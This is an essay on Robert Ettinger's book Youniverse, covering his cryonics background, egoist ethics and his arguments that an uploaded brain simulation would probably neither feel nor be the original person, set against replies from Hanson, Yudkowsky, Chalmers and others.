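# Robert Ettinger's "Youniverse" on uploading, identity and machine consciousness

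## The book, its author and the view it opposes

*Youniverse: Toward a Self-Centered Philosophy of Immortalism and Cryonics* (2009) is the last book of Robert Ettinger (1918–2011), a physics and mathematics teacher from Michigan who started the cryonics movement. Cryonics means storing a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In the book Ettinger builds an ethics on self-interest, asks what the self is, and discusses uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running a model of it on a computer so that the person might live on there. Many people who hope to live for centuries hope to do it by uploading. Ettinger also hoped for a much longer life, but he doubted that uploading would provide it. He thought that the computer would probably feel nothing, and that even if it did feel something, it would probably not be the person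 whose brain was scanned.

### Ettinger and cryonics

Lepore (2010), in *The Iceman*, a profile for *The New Yorker*, traces Ettinger's interest in immortality to 1931, when he read a magazine story called "The Jameson Satellite". In the story, a professor has his corpse sent into orbit, where the cold preserves it for millions of years. Mechanical men with organic brains then find it, repair the professor's brain and install it in a machine body. Ettinger later preferred to imagine his own revival with his original brain repaired, as in the story, rather than copied. He was seriously wounded in World War II, and bone grafts, then a new technique, saved his legs. The Cryonics Institute's statement on his death, PR Newswire's *Founder of Cryonics Movement Dies, is Frozen at Cryonics Institute* (2011), attributes his interest in future medicine to that operation.

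Ettinger finished a first version of *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1962 and circulated it privately; Doubleday published an expanded edition in June 1964. Mike Perry, a friend and fellow cryonicist, tells the story in *Cryonics* (2011), the magazine of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, the Institute's chief rival. Another writer, Evan Cooper, had independently worked out essentially the same idea in the same year, but Ettinger's book was the one that reached magazines, radio and television. The book argues that very low temperatures keep a dead body with essentially no deterioration, and that medicine, if civilisation lasts, should eventually learn to repair almost any damage, including the damage from freezing. Laboratory scientists generally do not believe the second claim. Lepore reports their view that even a perfectly repaired body would be, at best, a cadaver.

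*Man into Superman* followed in 1972, though other dates circulate, including 1970 in the Cryonics Institute's own statement. In it, Ettinger proposed that revived people improve their bodies and minds as well as having them repaired. The Cryonics Society, an advocacy group, counts the book among the founding texts of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. In 1976 Ettinger founded the Cryonics Institute, a non-profit organisation that freezes and stores patients. His mother became its first patient in 1977, and his two wives followed her. He became the 106th in July 2011, according to his obituary in The Independent.

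Ettinger's doubts about uploading did not come from pessimism about technology. Charles Platt, who quarrelled with him over freezing methods, recalled that Ettinger seemed to believe future science could fix pretty much anything.

### How *Youniverse* came out

The title appeared in print before the book did, in an "Afterword from Robert Ettinger youniverse" that Tandy and Stroud (2002) included in their collection *The Philosophy of Robert Ettinger*. Two years later Ettinger emailed a draft to several reviewers. One of them, Prisco (2004), wrote in *Youniverse, by Robert Ettinger (Sneak Preview)* that he expected publication in 2005. A first edition appeared, and when Ettinger advertised a new edition on a philosophy forum, he quoted a medical professor at Columbia who called the book a classic and a former president of Alcor who also praised it. Universal Publishers issued the new edition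 of Ettinger's *Youniverse* (2009) on 30 April 2009, as a paperback of 428 pages. Its subtitle added "of Immortalism and Cryonics" to the draft's "Toward a Self Centered Philosophy".

Prisco found in the draft a short history of philosophy in which Ettinger bashes nearly everybody, a chapter on the paradoxes of logic, and a discussion of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but Ettinger did not think it a big issue. Another chapter covers quantum physics and its interpretations, and the book also gives cryonicists ways to estimate their chances of revival. Ettinger writes plainly and sometimes rudely, calling the self-styled bioethicist "a new type of vermin or parasite".

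Prisco called the draft one of the great philosophy books of all time and expected to find it influential when he was revived from cryopreservation. There is little sign of that influence yet. The Cryonics Society's reading list of April 2026 begins with Ettinger's first two books but omits *Youniverse*, even though it has a philosophy section. That section recommends Perry's *Forever for All* (2000), which defends revival through functional replicas of people, roughly the opposite of Ettinger's late view. One reading list is weak evidence, but it suggests that people in Ettinger's own movement remember Perry's side of the argument better than his.

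### "Me-first" and "feel-good"

The Library of Congress files *Youniverse* under "Egoism", and its publisher describes it as an heir to the tradition of enlightened self-interest, opposed to ideologies that teach sacrifice for something greater than yourself. The book bases its ethics on two principles: your own interests rank first in your scale of values ("me-first"), and a goal is well chosen if it leads you to feel better ("feel-good").

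According to Prisco, Ettinger derives these views from human nature rather than treating them as axioms: "me" is the only part of the world anyone experiences directly, so "me" has to come first. In the forum post he put the psychological half more bluntly, writing that selfish reasons are "the only kind there are, when motivation is conscious".

Ettinger holds that altruism can and should follow from the same two principles. Prisco gives his own review as an example. He could go for a beer instead of writing it, and the beer would feel good at once, but writing feels better because he wants the book's ideas to spread. He supposes that Mother Teresa felt good most of the time. Ettinger discussed a more practical case in a 2003 article on the cost of revival, which Alcor reprinted. Some cryonicists want a private trust fund reserved for their own revival, but Ettinger and his wife Mae decided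 to leave most of their money to the Cryonics Institute with no such restriction. A stronger organisation improves every patient's chances, including theirs, so this seemingly generous gift was also prudent.

These are two different derivations. In the trust-fund case, helping others benefits the helper in return, while in Prisco's the reward is the helping itself. An old objection to egoism applies to Prisco's version: if a stranger's relief makes me feel good, that is presumably because I already cared about the stranger, so the good feeling is a by-product of my motive rather than the motive itself. The starting point is also shaky, because that I feel only my own pain is a fact about what I can observe, and concluding anything from it about what I should value requires a further premise.

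Ettinger's doubts about uploading do not depend on his ethics, but his ethics makes a mistake about uploading more serious. Suppose that in the year 2200 a computer runs a mind that has all your memories and appears happy. Someone who values happiness wherever it occurs needs to know only whether the mind really feels happy, but a follower of Ettinger also needs to know whether the mind is you. A "me-first" philosophy therefore has no content without an account of what "me" is.

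Ettinger's draft runs through a series of cases. At one end, you wake up after surgery, and his answer to "Are you still you?" is "definitely yes". At the other end, a machine scans your brain and somebody runs your memories on a computer a couple of centuries later, and his answer is "probably no".

### Uploading and the pattern view

That last case is the usual form of uploading. A scanner records the brain in enough detail to capture whatever determines memory and character, though nobody yet knows how much detail that requires. The scan then becomes a simulation, a program that calculates how a system behaves, and a computer runs it. A simulation of a whole brain is also called an emulation. None of this is possible today for a human brain, but the dispute is about what would happen if it were.

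Why would anyone expect to survive it? The usual reason is the pattern view: a person is a pattern of information, and survives wherever the pattern continues. Ettinger calls it the "information paradigm". On this view nerve tissue matters only as the substrate, the physical material in which the process happens to run. The case for it goes like this:

1. The brain processes information. Signals come in from the senses, the brain combines them with what it has stored, and signals go out to the muscles.
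2. The mind is that information and its processing. Nothing else about the brain is essential to it.
3. Information can move from one substrate to another, and so can the processing. A computer can therefore hold the mind that the brain held.

Hardly anyone disputes that the brain processes information, but the claim that the mind *is* this processing needs more support. Its defenders offer two arguments. The first is functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of. *Substrate Independence 101*, from the transhumanist think tank IEET, concludes that if the function were rebuilt from other parts, or on an entirely different substrate, the experience should be the same. The second argument is that the body's matter is continually replaced. The Foresight Institute's *cryonics and philosophy of mind* describes the mind as a stable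 pattern in a flow of matter and energy, so the physical stuff keeps changing while "the real you, the pattern, remains".

The turnover argument makes a good but limited point. If your atoms are replaced and you remain, then you are not a particular set of atoms. But the new atoms are of the same kinds as the old, and they join a living brain that keeps working. So the argument doesn't rule out the view that a person needs a continuing brain, or that a mind needs some sort of nerve tissue.

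The Foresight Institute's piece uses the theory of computation to argue that the processing can be moved. Mathematicians have devised many kinds of universal computer, including Alan Turing's imaginary machine and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Given enough time and memory, each can carry out any computation that any other can. This is settled mathematics, and it shows that computations can move freely between substrates. Whether minds can move with them depends on whether minds are computations, which is the question in the second step.

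Supporters of the pattern view think lives are at stake. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, the grandchildren of people now living look back in disbelief at ancestors who died of "ignorance and superstition" when they could have preserved their neural circuitry, the seat of the self. Ettinger could have replied that someone who accepts uploading in place of a repaired brain also dies if they are wrong about what a person is. A cautious person can't just pick the safe side, because each side thinks the other's choice is fatal.

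### What Ettinger held

Outside the book itself, most of Ettinger's case against uploading appears in two texts, which this account follows: Prisco's review of the draft and a selection titled "Can You Build a Locomotive out of Helium?" Aschwin de Wolf, the editor of Alcor's magazine, compiled the second after Ettinger's death from passages of *Youniverse* and messages to the Cryonics Institute's mailing list. Its title is a question that Ettinger sent to the list two days before he died. De Wolf had asked him several times for an article on the subject, and Ettinger had politely declined. The selection is sympathetic to Ettinger, since de Wolf also thought many of the arguments for uploading premature or circular. It is also incomplete, as Ettinger counted at least fifteen arguments of his own and de Wolf did not claim to include them all.

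In the book, Ettinger calls the uploading thesis "probably wrong, although (as usual) it's too soon to be sure". People who met him only in online debates could miss this uncertainty; de Wolf says Ettinger sometimes seemed to rule out uploading almost categorically.

He was also a materialist. Defenders of the pattern view sometimes accuse doubters of dualism, the belief that mind and matter are separate things. The charge annoyed Ettinger, and I think most readers, including materialists, would agree with him that a mind can be wholly physical and still need a particular kind of physical material. He added that he would not feel at all dehumanised if the pattern view turned out to be right.

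Ettinger placed himself among the radicals in what he expected of AI. But he wrote that "intelligence is not life", and by life he meant life with subjective experience, or feeling, his usual word for what it is like to be someone. A machine's intelligence alone, however great, would not persuade him that it felt anything.

Ettinger's statements about machine consciousness vary in strength. He concedes in one passage that a machine could conceivably be conscious, says in another that we must reserve judgment until we know the mechanism of feeling, and concludes in a third that consciousness on an inorganic substrate is unlikely. Not knowing how feeling arises is a reason to reserve judgment, but it gives no more reason to set the odds low than to set them high. To conclude that machine consciousness is unlikely, Ettinger needs some positive reason to think that nerve tissue is special.

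Prisco attacks even the modest version. He agrees with Ettinger that a conscious program is an unproven assumption, but says the same is true of his assumption that he will wake up tomorrow, and he plans his life around that one. If good brain scans arrive, he expects to try uploading. The comparison is a bit too easy, because thousands of past mornings support the belief about tomorrow and no comparable record supports the belief about programs. Prisco's better point is that the assumption about programs fits his other beliefs about the world, and people do have to act on such judgments before they have proof.

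### Two doubts

Ettinger introduces uploading as an idea that many people take to follow from machine consciousness. They reason that because computers will be conscious, you can live on in one. But this inference has a gap, and its premise and conclusion can each be doubted separately.

The first doubt is whether the upload would be conscious. Perhaps feeling depends on some part or process of the brain that a computer would lack. Ettinger calls this the "self circuit", and it has not yet been discovered. The second doubt is whether the upload would be you. It might feel, remember your childhood and answer to your name, and still be a different person who began to exist when the program started.

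Whether a machine can have feelings and whether a scanned person survives are separate questions. Even if engineers built a machine that certainly had feelings, it would not show that a scanned person survives. Some supporters of functionalism also separate the two questions. *Substrate Independence 101* calls it a misinterpretation to suppose that selves could jump at will between substrates, like the characters in Greg Egan's science fiction who travel as wireless signals. The distinction is easy to miss in the pattern view, which answers both questions with the single premise that you are the pattern. If that is true, anything that runs the pattern has a mind, and that mind is yours.

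For someone with Ettinger's ethics, uploading is worth having only if the upload would be conscious and would be you. Ettinger gives no probabilities, but as an illustration, if there is an even chance that the upload is conscious, and an even chance that a conscious upload is you, the chance that you wake up in the computer is one in four. He therefore needs to win only one of the two arguments to make his case against uploading.

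## Whether a simulation has the properties of what it simulates

Anyone who expects to live on in a computer has to assume that a simulated brain would do everything important that the real one did, including feel. Ettinger thought that people found this assumption easy because they mixed up a thing with an accurate description of it. His argument, which Alcor's magazine printed under the heading "The Map is not the Territory", has three steps:

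1. A simulation is a coded description. It consists of symbols that stand for the states of a thing, and rules for working out the next states from the present ones.
2. A description of a thing is not the thing, however accurate it is, and it need not have the thing's properties.
3. So a simulation of a brain is not a brain, and we can't assume that it has a brain's properties, such as feeling.

Defenders of the pattern view answer the second step by arguing that a good simulation, unlike a portrait or a biography, is isomorphic to the original, meaning that every relevant state of the brain has a counterpart in the program and the counterparts follow one another in the same order. Ettinger replied that someone still has to show that isomorphism is enough. He called this "an assumption, not self-evidently permissible".

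### Water and hydrogen

The main example in *Youniverse* is water. A program can in principle predict what a water molecule will do in virtually all circumstances. The example uses 6.02 × 10²³ computers, each modelling one molecule. That many real molecules make up a mole of water, which weighs 18 grams, a little more than a tablespoonful. But the computers do not contain 18 grams of water, and Ettinger remarks that you will have a hard time drinking the simulated water or watering your plants with it.

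You could object that separate computers don't even simulate a tablespoon of water, because water is liquid only through the forces between its molecules. Connecting the computers, so that each one calculates how its molecule pulls on its neighbours, would answer this objection. The network would then simulate a liquid that has surface tension and boils at the right temperature, but it still couldn't water plants.

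Ettinger used a smaller example in a message to the Cryonics Institute's mailing list in September 2010. Write down the quantum description of a hydrogen atom in its ground state, the state of lowest energy. It fits on one line:

ψ(r) = e^(−r/a) / √(πa³)

Here r is the distance from the nucleus and a is about 0.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. The square of ψ gives how likely the electron is to be near any given point. Two real hydrogen atoms can combine into a molecule, but two sheets of paper with this formula on them can't. Writing out the much harder mathematics of the molecule would only produce another description on paper.

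The water example is better than the paper one because its computers are running. The states of a running program cause one another, somewhat as the states of a brain do, whereas marks on a page do nothing.

Ettinger aimed the hydrogen example at Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Ettinger, Yudkowsky and other "uploaders" claim that a map of a system effectively has the same properties as the original. If they mean any system, the hydrogen example refutes them. But Yudkowsky made a narrower claim in a 2008 blog post. He wrote that a highly detailed model of him "may not be me", but that it would at least think it was Eliezer Yudkowsky. If asked whether it was conscious, he wrote, it would say that it seemed to have subjective experiences, for much the same reason that he says so. This claim is about minds and what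 causes people to report their feelings, and it implies nothing about hydrogen.

Yudkowsky met nearly the same objection in a 2010 video conversation with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, which MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) later made available in writing. Pigliucci gave the example of photosynthesis, saying that a simulation of all the chemical reactions in a leaf will never produce any sugar. By viewers' accounts, Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like arithmetic, where the same answer is just as good in any form. One viewer complained that Pigliucci kept talking about consciousness while Yudkowsky kept replying about intelligence, which would explain why neither persuaded the other.

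### What a simulation does reproduce

The pseudonymous blogger Disagreeable Me (2013) makes the arithmetic reply in *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis*, arguing that a simulated calculator is still a calculator because "once you're simulating a computation, you're doing the computation". If a program imitates a pocket calculator down to the last transistor and you enter 1234 × 5678, it displays 7,006,652. This is the actual product of the two numbers, and you can use it in your accounts.

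Conscious Entities (2014), a blog on the philosophy of mind, gives an example besides arithmetic. A computer simulation of a flight to Paris doesn't take you there, but a computer that calculates the route finds the actual route you would follow if you went. A novel is similar, since it can be a paperback or an audiobook without losing anything essential.

Simulation reproduces some things and not others, so Ettinger's argument depends on whether a mind is like water or like addition. The water example can't settle this, because it shows only that some things need the right material, and the calculator shows that others don't. Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI*, makes the same point about a simulated storm that wets nobody, and adds that the answer about consciousness is far from obvious either way.

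Part of what a brain does is clearly like addition. It sends signals to muscles, and a computer that calculated the right signals could send them to a robot's arm, which would really move. Ettinger could accept all of that, so the remaining disagreement is about whether a computer could feel.

Disagreeable Me thinks that feeling belongs with addition too, unless consciousness is "a physical substance or a state of physical matter", and calls both ideas outmoded. The first is outmoded, but the second is roughly what a materialist like Ettinger believes. On his view, being conscious is a condition that matter can be in, as being magnetised is. Calling that view outmoded dismisses it without giving an argument against it.

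The discussion below the post does contain an argument, however. If physical laws are computable, a computer could in principle simulate a brain and behave just as the brain does. If consciousness were separable from the processing, it would therefore add nothing for natural selection to favour. Since it evolved anyway, it probably isn't separable. A reader made the good objection that evolution produces plenty of side effects. Human blood, for example, is red only because the material that carries its oxygen, haemoglobin, is red. The colour plays no part in carrying oxygen, and horseshoe crabs use a different molecule that makes their blood blue. Disagreeable Me answers that consciousness is too special to be an accident of that kind, but concedes that the argument isn't ironclad.

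Even if feeling is a kind of computation, a simulated brain might carry out the wrong one. Engineers used to calculate integrals, the areas under curves, with a ball rolling on a spinning disk. A digital computer gets the same number through quite different steps, by adding up thin slices. If consciousness depends on the steps, a conscious simulation would have to follow steps similar to the brain's as well as predict what the brain will do next. Nobody knows how similar they would need to be.

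### Toy motors and a helium locomotive

Someone on the mailing list had argued that the human mind is a machine, and that a machine made of another material can duplicate the function of any machine. Ettinger replied by asking whether you could build a locomotive out of helium. You couldn't, because helium stays a gas down to about four degrees above absolute zero and never freezes at ordinary pressure, so you couldn't make a wheel or a boiler from it.

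In *Youniverse*, Ettinger also asks whether you could build a machine that depends on magnetism if all you had were rigid parts that push on one another. His examples are an electric motor made of Tinkertoys (a wooden construction set) and a synchrotron (which uses magnets to steer fast particles round a ring) made of boards and nails. He concludes that "not all media are created equal", and that organic brains may have potentialities that exist nowhere else in the universe.

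This refutes the claim about *any* machine and *any* material, since one counterexample is enough. But hardly anyone needs so broad a claim to defend uploading. They need only the claim that electronics can do what nerve tissue does, and the helium example isn't evidence against that. Locomotives run well with parts of steel, brass or aluminium, and silicon might likewise be a suitable material for minds, or it might be as unsuitable as helium is for locomotives.

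A lot also depends on what counts as the function. Tinkertoys can't produce a magnetic field, but if the motor only has to turn a shaft, a falling weight and some string will do. If the function is to process information, Tinkertoys are good enough. In the 1970s, students at MIT built a Tinkertoy computer that plays noughts and crosses. Ettinger anticipates this point and grants that rods and gears, as in Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century mechanical computers, can presumably do any kind of information processing. But when he asks whether they could conceivably be conscious, he answers "I doubt it".

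The argument rests mostly on that doubt, which is an intuition many people share. But a neuron looks no more promising when described as a bag of salty fluid that lets ions in and out, and we know that neurons somehow produce consciousness. Ettinger made the point more fairly in a message of September 2010, where he argued that we don't know what physical condition or process constitutes consciousness, so we can't know that a simulation has it.

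### Is the brain a computational device?

Ettinger also accused his opponents of circular reasoning. They apply claims about "all computational devices" to the brain, when the dispute is over whether the brain is "something more than a computational device". He found the comparison plausible but not proven.

In September 2012, a year after Ettinger's death, the economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argued about uploading on their blogs. Hanson expects computer emulations of people to take over most work one day. Caplan first objected (Econlib, 2012) that Hanson had mistaken a metaphor for a fact. Cars are mechanical horses, Caplan argued, but they don't eat oats. Similarly, he wrote, the mind is a computer only metaphorically, so we can't infer that we could upload a mind because we can upload a computer's data.

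Hanson replied that he meant it literally. He said that minds function to process signals, brains are the physical devices that do it, and engineers know how to reproduce signal processing in quite different devices. In his second Econlib post (2012), Caplan called this an empty truth and said Hanson had admitted several times to using "signal processor" so broadly that everything is one. A rock, for example, "processes signals" about the heat around it by warming up. Caplan argued that if the term covers rocks, we learn nothing special about minds by applying it to them. Ettinger had made a similar point in *Youniverse*, writing that all physical interactions involve information processing in some sense, "but that isn't all they do". One of Caplan's readers noticed the resemblance and posted a link to the helium piece.

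Hanson replied in *Functions /= Tautologies*, on Overcoming Bias, that the theory of structural support isn't empty just because any object can be analysed for the support it gives. We can use it to predict what table legs will look like and to choose a substitute if one is missing. Similarly, evolution shaped a fish's brain to turn signals about prey and predators into directions for swimming, and knowing this helps us predict how the brain is put together and which details of a cell we must copy to replace it.

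This does free Hanson from the charge of circularity as far as signals are concerned, because his evidence that brains process signals doesn't presuppose that minds can move to computers. But a wooden table leg can burn as well as hold up a table. A steel replacement would support the table just as well but wouldn't burn, and a theory of structural support doesn't cover that difference. A replacement that handles the brain's signals will feel if feeling is to the brain as support is to the leg, but it may not if feeling is more like burning.

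Hanson's theory doesn't specify which, and it doesn't have to for his purposes. In Hanson (1994), an article for the magazine *Extropy*, he allows that some people will doubt that an upload feels anything, but says many people will believe it does because it must still act as if it feels. That is enough for a forecast about wages. When Caplan reviewed Hanson's book *The Age of Em* at Econlib (2016), he complained that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind", but an economist can fairly leave the question open. Someone deciding whether to upload *themselves* needs the further premise that feeling comes with the signal processing, and adding it without argument would be exactly the mistake that Ettinger described.

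In *Beware Concept Intuitions*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains Caplan's resistance differently, saying that Caplan trusts an intuition that mind and matter are separate categories. Even if that is true of Caplan, it doesn't fit Ettinger, who was a materialist.

Paul Crowley, a reader of Caplan's first post, tried to avoid the dispute over definitions. He wrote that the case for uploading doesn't need the brain to be a computer, because a computer can in principle simulate any physical process. A friend of his simulates the acoustics of oil wells, and nobody supposes that the well is a computer. Crowley is right that this argument isn't circular, but it has the same problem as the tablespoon of water, since the simulated well makes no sound. Ettinger's two objections are therefore stronger together than separately. An uploader who says only that the brain is physical has to explain why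 simulating it yields more than a description, and can explain this by saying that the mind is a computation, but must then prove that it is.

### Imperfect physics

The discussion so far has assumed a perfect simulation, but Ettinger pointed out in *Youniverse* that no real one will be perfect. Programmers will have to rely on current theories of physics, which physicists know to be incomplete and almost certainly wrong in places. We can't yet tell whether the errors would make the simulated brain differ seriously from the real one, or rule out feeling. But we know the simulation would be wrong, and Ettinger thought this alone justified withholding judgment.

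Hanson had answered a version of this fifteen years before the book appeared. In a 1994 article, he imagines dividing the brain into small units, such as cells or synapses (the junctions between cells), and finding a "good enough" model of how each unit responds to its neighbours. He argues that such a model should exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are local and finite, and because brain states are stable against small disturbances, such as a slight fever or bumping into a door. Errors in the model that are smaller than these disturbances shouldn't matter either. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that effects of quantum gravity, where current theory is incomplete, play an important role in the brain, but Hanson finds this extremely unlikely.

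The writer Tim Lee raised a harder objection, which Hanson quotes in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on Overcoming Bias. Lee argues that we can emulate one computer on another because its designers decided which details matter, but nobody designed the brain, so a modeller has to guess, and small errors in each neuron will grow as they do in a weather forecast. Hanson replies that natural selection designed the brain, because a device that processes signals has to keep them separate from everything else happening inside it to work well. The weather was never under that pressure. He notes that 200,000 people then had artificial ears, which work without imitating the ear's physics in detail, and that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most jobs.

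A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post *your mind is literally a signal processing system* accepts the principle but doubts that evolution fully followed it. Evolution can only modify what is already there, so the brain may rely on physical "impurities" that an engineer would have removed. Hanson expected early models to go mad if they got details such as the hormonal control of emotion wrong. The artificial ear is weaker evidence about feeling than it seems, because it sends its signals to a living brain, which does the hearing.

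Still, Hanson has the stronger argument here. Every engineering model is wrong somewhere, yet aeroplanes designed with such models fly. Errors in a simulation are a reason for doubt only if they affect something that matters, and Ettinger names no such error. He also doesn't need the argument, because if a description isn't the thing described, a simulation wouldn't feel even if its physics were perfect. And if a mind is like addition, in that simulating it produces the real thing, slightly wrong physics need not prevent a simulation from having one.

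Studies of real brains are more relevant to this part of the dispute than to the rest. In 2024 Dorkenwald and colleagues published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. That year Shiu and colleagues used the diagram to build a running model with very crude neurons that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing roughly 200,000 cells. Nobody has emulated a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons.

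The fly model supports Hanson's view that a simulation can leave out most of the physics and still get some of the signals right. We can't tell from it whether the model tastes anything, and we don't know for certain that the fly does. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, suggests that work on emulation could aid philosophical research, and failed emulations might help more than successful ones. If emulations kept misbehaving however much detail their builders added, that would be evidence that brains depend on something the programs leave out. Ettinger could still ask whether an emulation that behaved perfectly felt anything.

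## Feeling, the Turing test and the self circuit

Ettinger distinguished intelligence, which is an ability, from feeling. You can watch a machine prove a theorem and measure its speed, but you can't observe whether it enjoys doing so.

In the passages of *Youniverse* that Alcor printed, Ettinger's "original objection" to uploading starts from this difference. We know that feeling exists in organic brains, but we don't know how they produce it. "Meat machines" may have some unique quality that lets feeling emerge, so he argues that we must reserve judgment about "inorganic people" until someone isolates the mechanism.

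The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, says we have no idea how either a silicon system or a neural system could be conscious, and "the gap is just as wide in both cases". He knows of no principled difference that would let neurons feel but not silicon, so he thinks our default attitude should be that both can.

That default is too generous. When you don't know the mechanism, failing to see a relevant difference is weak evidence that there is none. Before physicists understood magnetism, someone who had only seen iron magnets couldn't have named a principled difference between iron, nickel and copper, yet nickel can be made into a magnet and copper can't. With metals, you can hold a sample near a nail and find out. Chalmers points out that we have no "consciousness meter", and much of the dispute is about what could serve as one.

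### The paper tape

Ettinger tried to make his doubt more persuasive with Turing's imaginary machine, which defenders of the pattern view use to argue that minds can move between substrates. The machine, which Turing described in 1936, has a paper tape divided into squares and a head that reads one square at a time. The head is always in one of a fixed number of states. A table of rules sets what the head writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the mark it reads.

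To add one to a binary number, for instance, the head starts at the rightmost digit. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square left. If it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. These rules turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

Such a machine can do whatever a digital computer can. A computer's memory is a long row of ones and zeros, which would fit on the tape. At each step the processor reads a few of them and changes a few by fixed rules. The head can do the same, though it may have to move far along the tape to reach the right squares. Turing also showed that one machine can follow any other machine's rule table if that table is written on its tape, so one simple machine can run every program.

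Ettinger concludes that a tape could in theory hold a conversation by teleprinter in the style of a particular person, well enough to fool that person's husband or wife. His argument then runs like this:

1. A paper tape can carry out any program that a computer can.
2. If running the right program were enough for feeling, a tape that ran it would feel.
3. A paper tape can't feel.
4. So running the right program isn't enough for feeling.

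Ettinger's second step is fair to his opponents. Paul Thagard, who argues against functionalism in *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mindbody functionalism*, traces it to Hilary Putnam's 1960s proposal that we can think of minds as Turing machines, whether brains or computers perform the operations. A functionalist who accepts Putnam's proposal has to accept that the tape is conscious or give up the theory.

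The argument therefore depends on the third step, and Ettinger gives no reason for it except that it is obvious. A tape isn't conscious, he writes, "even when it is moving". But a tape would have to move a great deal to match a brain. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match what a human brain does. If the tape performed one of these operations every second, it would need roughly 32 million years to do what a brain does in one second. Even that rate is generous, since each operation would take many moves of the head.

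Nobody has reliable intuitions about a machine like that. People instead picture a few metres of paper sliding past a pencil, which surely feels nothing. Intuitions about Ettinger's mechanical computer of rods and gears are unreliable too. Its parts are slow and simple, but so are neurons, which rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and no single neuron understands anything about husbands or wives.

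Gottfried Leibniz used this intuition against brains in 1714. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a person could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing on one another, he wrote, and never anything to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception isn't mechanical. As a materialist, Ettinger had to reject that conclusion about the brain, so he couldn't consistently put much trust in the same intuition when it is applied to paper.

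A functionalist can also deny that the tape feels without denying that any computer could. Derek Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses the word "enbrainment" for the degree to which dedicated pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of a computation. Human brains are relatively enbrained because different circuits serve different functions, whereas a single head carries out every step on the tape. If feeling needs enbrainment, the tape feels nothing even when it runs the right program. But ordinary computers aren't very enbrained either, since they pass most of their work through a few shared processors. Anyone who answers Ettinger this way concedes that the hardware matters, and has to hope that future uploads run on chips laid out more like brains.

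### The Turing test and zombies

Turing also devised the best-known candidate for a consciousness meter, although he didn't intend it as one. In 1950 he proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with how well a machine could play. He wrote that there was some mystery about consciousness, but that we needn't solve it to answer his question.

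Ettinger called the Turing test "baloney" in a message to the Cryonics Institute's mailing list in September 2010. He objected that it gives both false negatives and false positives. A child could do badly at it. Eliza, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, fooled many people by playing a psychotherapist, though nobody claims it was alive. It mostly picked out key words and turned the user's statements into questions.

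The child is a weak example, because Turing never claimed that a player who fails can't think. Eliza is a better one, but the people it fooled were usually chatting with it and weren't trying to catch it out. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, tested Eliza and some large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, in something much closer to Turing's game. In two randomised, preregistered experiments, each interrogator spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a program at the same time and then chose which was the person. Interrogators who guessed at random would choose the program 50% of the time.

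| Program | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a human character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a human character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| Eliza | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

Eliza did poorly in this experiment, so Ettinger's example doesn't refute a properly run test. GPT-4.5 supports his case much better. Interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time, and that rate halved when the researchers left out the instructions to play a shy young person fluent in internet slang. It is hard to believe that such instructions determine whether GPT-4.5 feels anything. The experiment measured how well a program imitates a person, but we can't call the 73% a false positive for consciousness unless we already know that GPT-4.5 feels nothing.

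Ettinger also objected to the belief that whatever behaves like a person must be a person. He thought that zombies might exist, meaning systems that act conscious but feel nothing. Such systems would differ from people on the inside, as Eliza does. Philosophers often use "zombie" to mean a being that is identical to a person in every atom but has no experience. Ettinger's objection doesn't depend on that kind of zombie, and a materialist has good reason to deny that one could exist.

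But an upload would also differ from Eliza internally. A language model learns to write as people do, and people often write about their feelings, so it would too, whether or not it had any. An upload would talk about its feelings because its builders had copied the mechanism that makes the original person talk about theirs. If that mechanism involves having feelings, the copy may well have them. Chatbots fool people easily, which makes conversation unreliable evidence of feeling, but this gives us little reason to think that an emulated brain would be a zombie.

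### The self circuit

Ettinger thought we should look for the mechanism behind feeling, which he called the self circuit, rather than the behaviour. Prisco describes the term as a placeholder for something nobody has found yet, a mixture of information and "wetware" (slang for nerve tissue) that produces and sustains consciousness. So the self circuit is neither a special substance nor a program. It also has a role in Ettinger's account of survival.

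It is reasonable to name the self circuit before anyone has found it, but nobody can yet derive predictions from it like those Gregor Mendel derived from his hereditary "factors". Mendel wrote about these factors in the 1860s, long before anyone knew that genes were made of DNA. He could use them to predict that a certain cross of pea plants would give about three tall plants to each short one, and such predictions helped later biologists find out what the factors were.

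The term "self circuit" suggests one place in the brain, but neuroscience offers little support for that idea. Ben Best, who later led the Cryonics Institute, looked for the physical basis of the self because he wanted to know what cryonics has to preserve. In *Neurophysiology and Mental Function*, he finds no centre of consciousness. Separate regions of the visual cortex handle colour, motion and depth, and they don't all send their output to any single place. A patient who loses the motion region sees life as a series of still pictures but can still recognise what is in them. Best adds that if a little viewer in the brain put the picture together, we would have to explain the viewer's brain as well.

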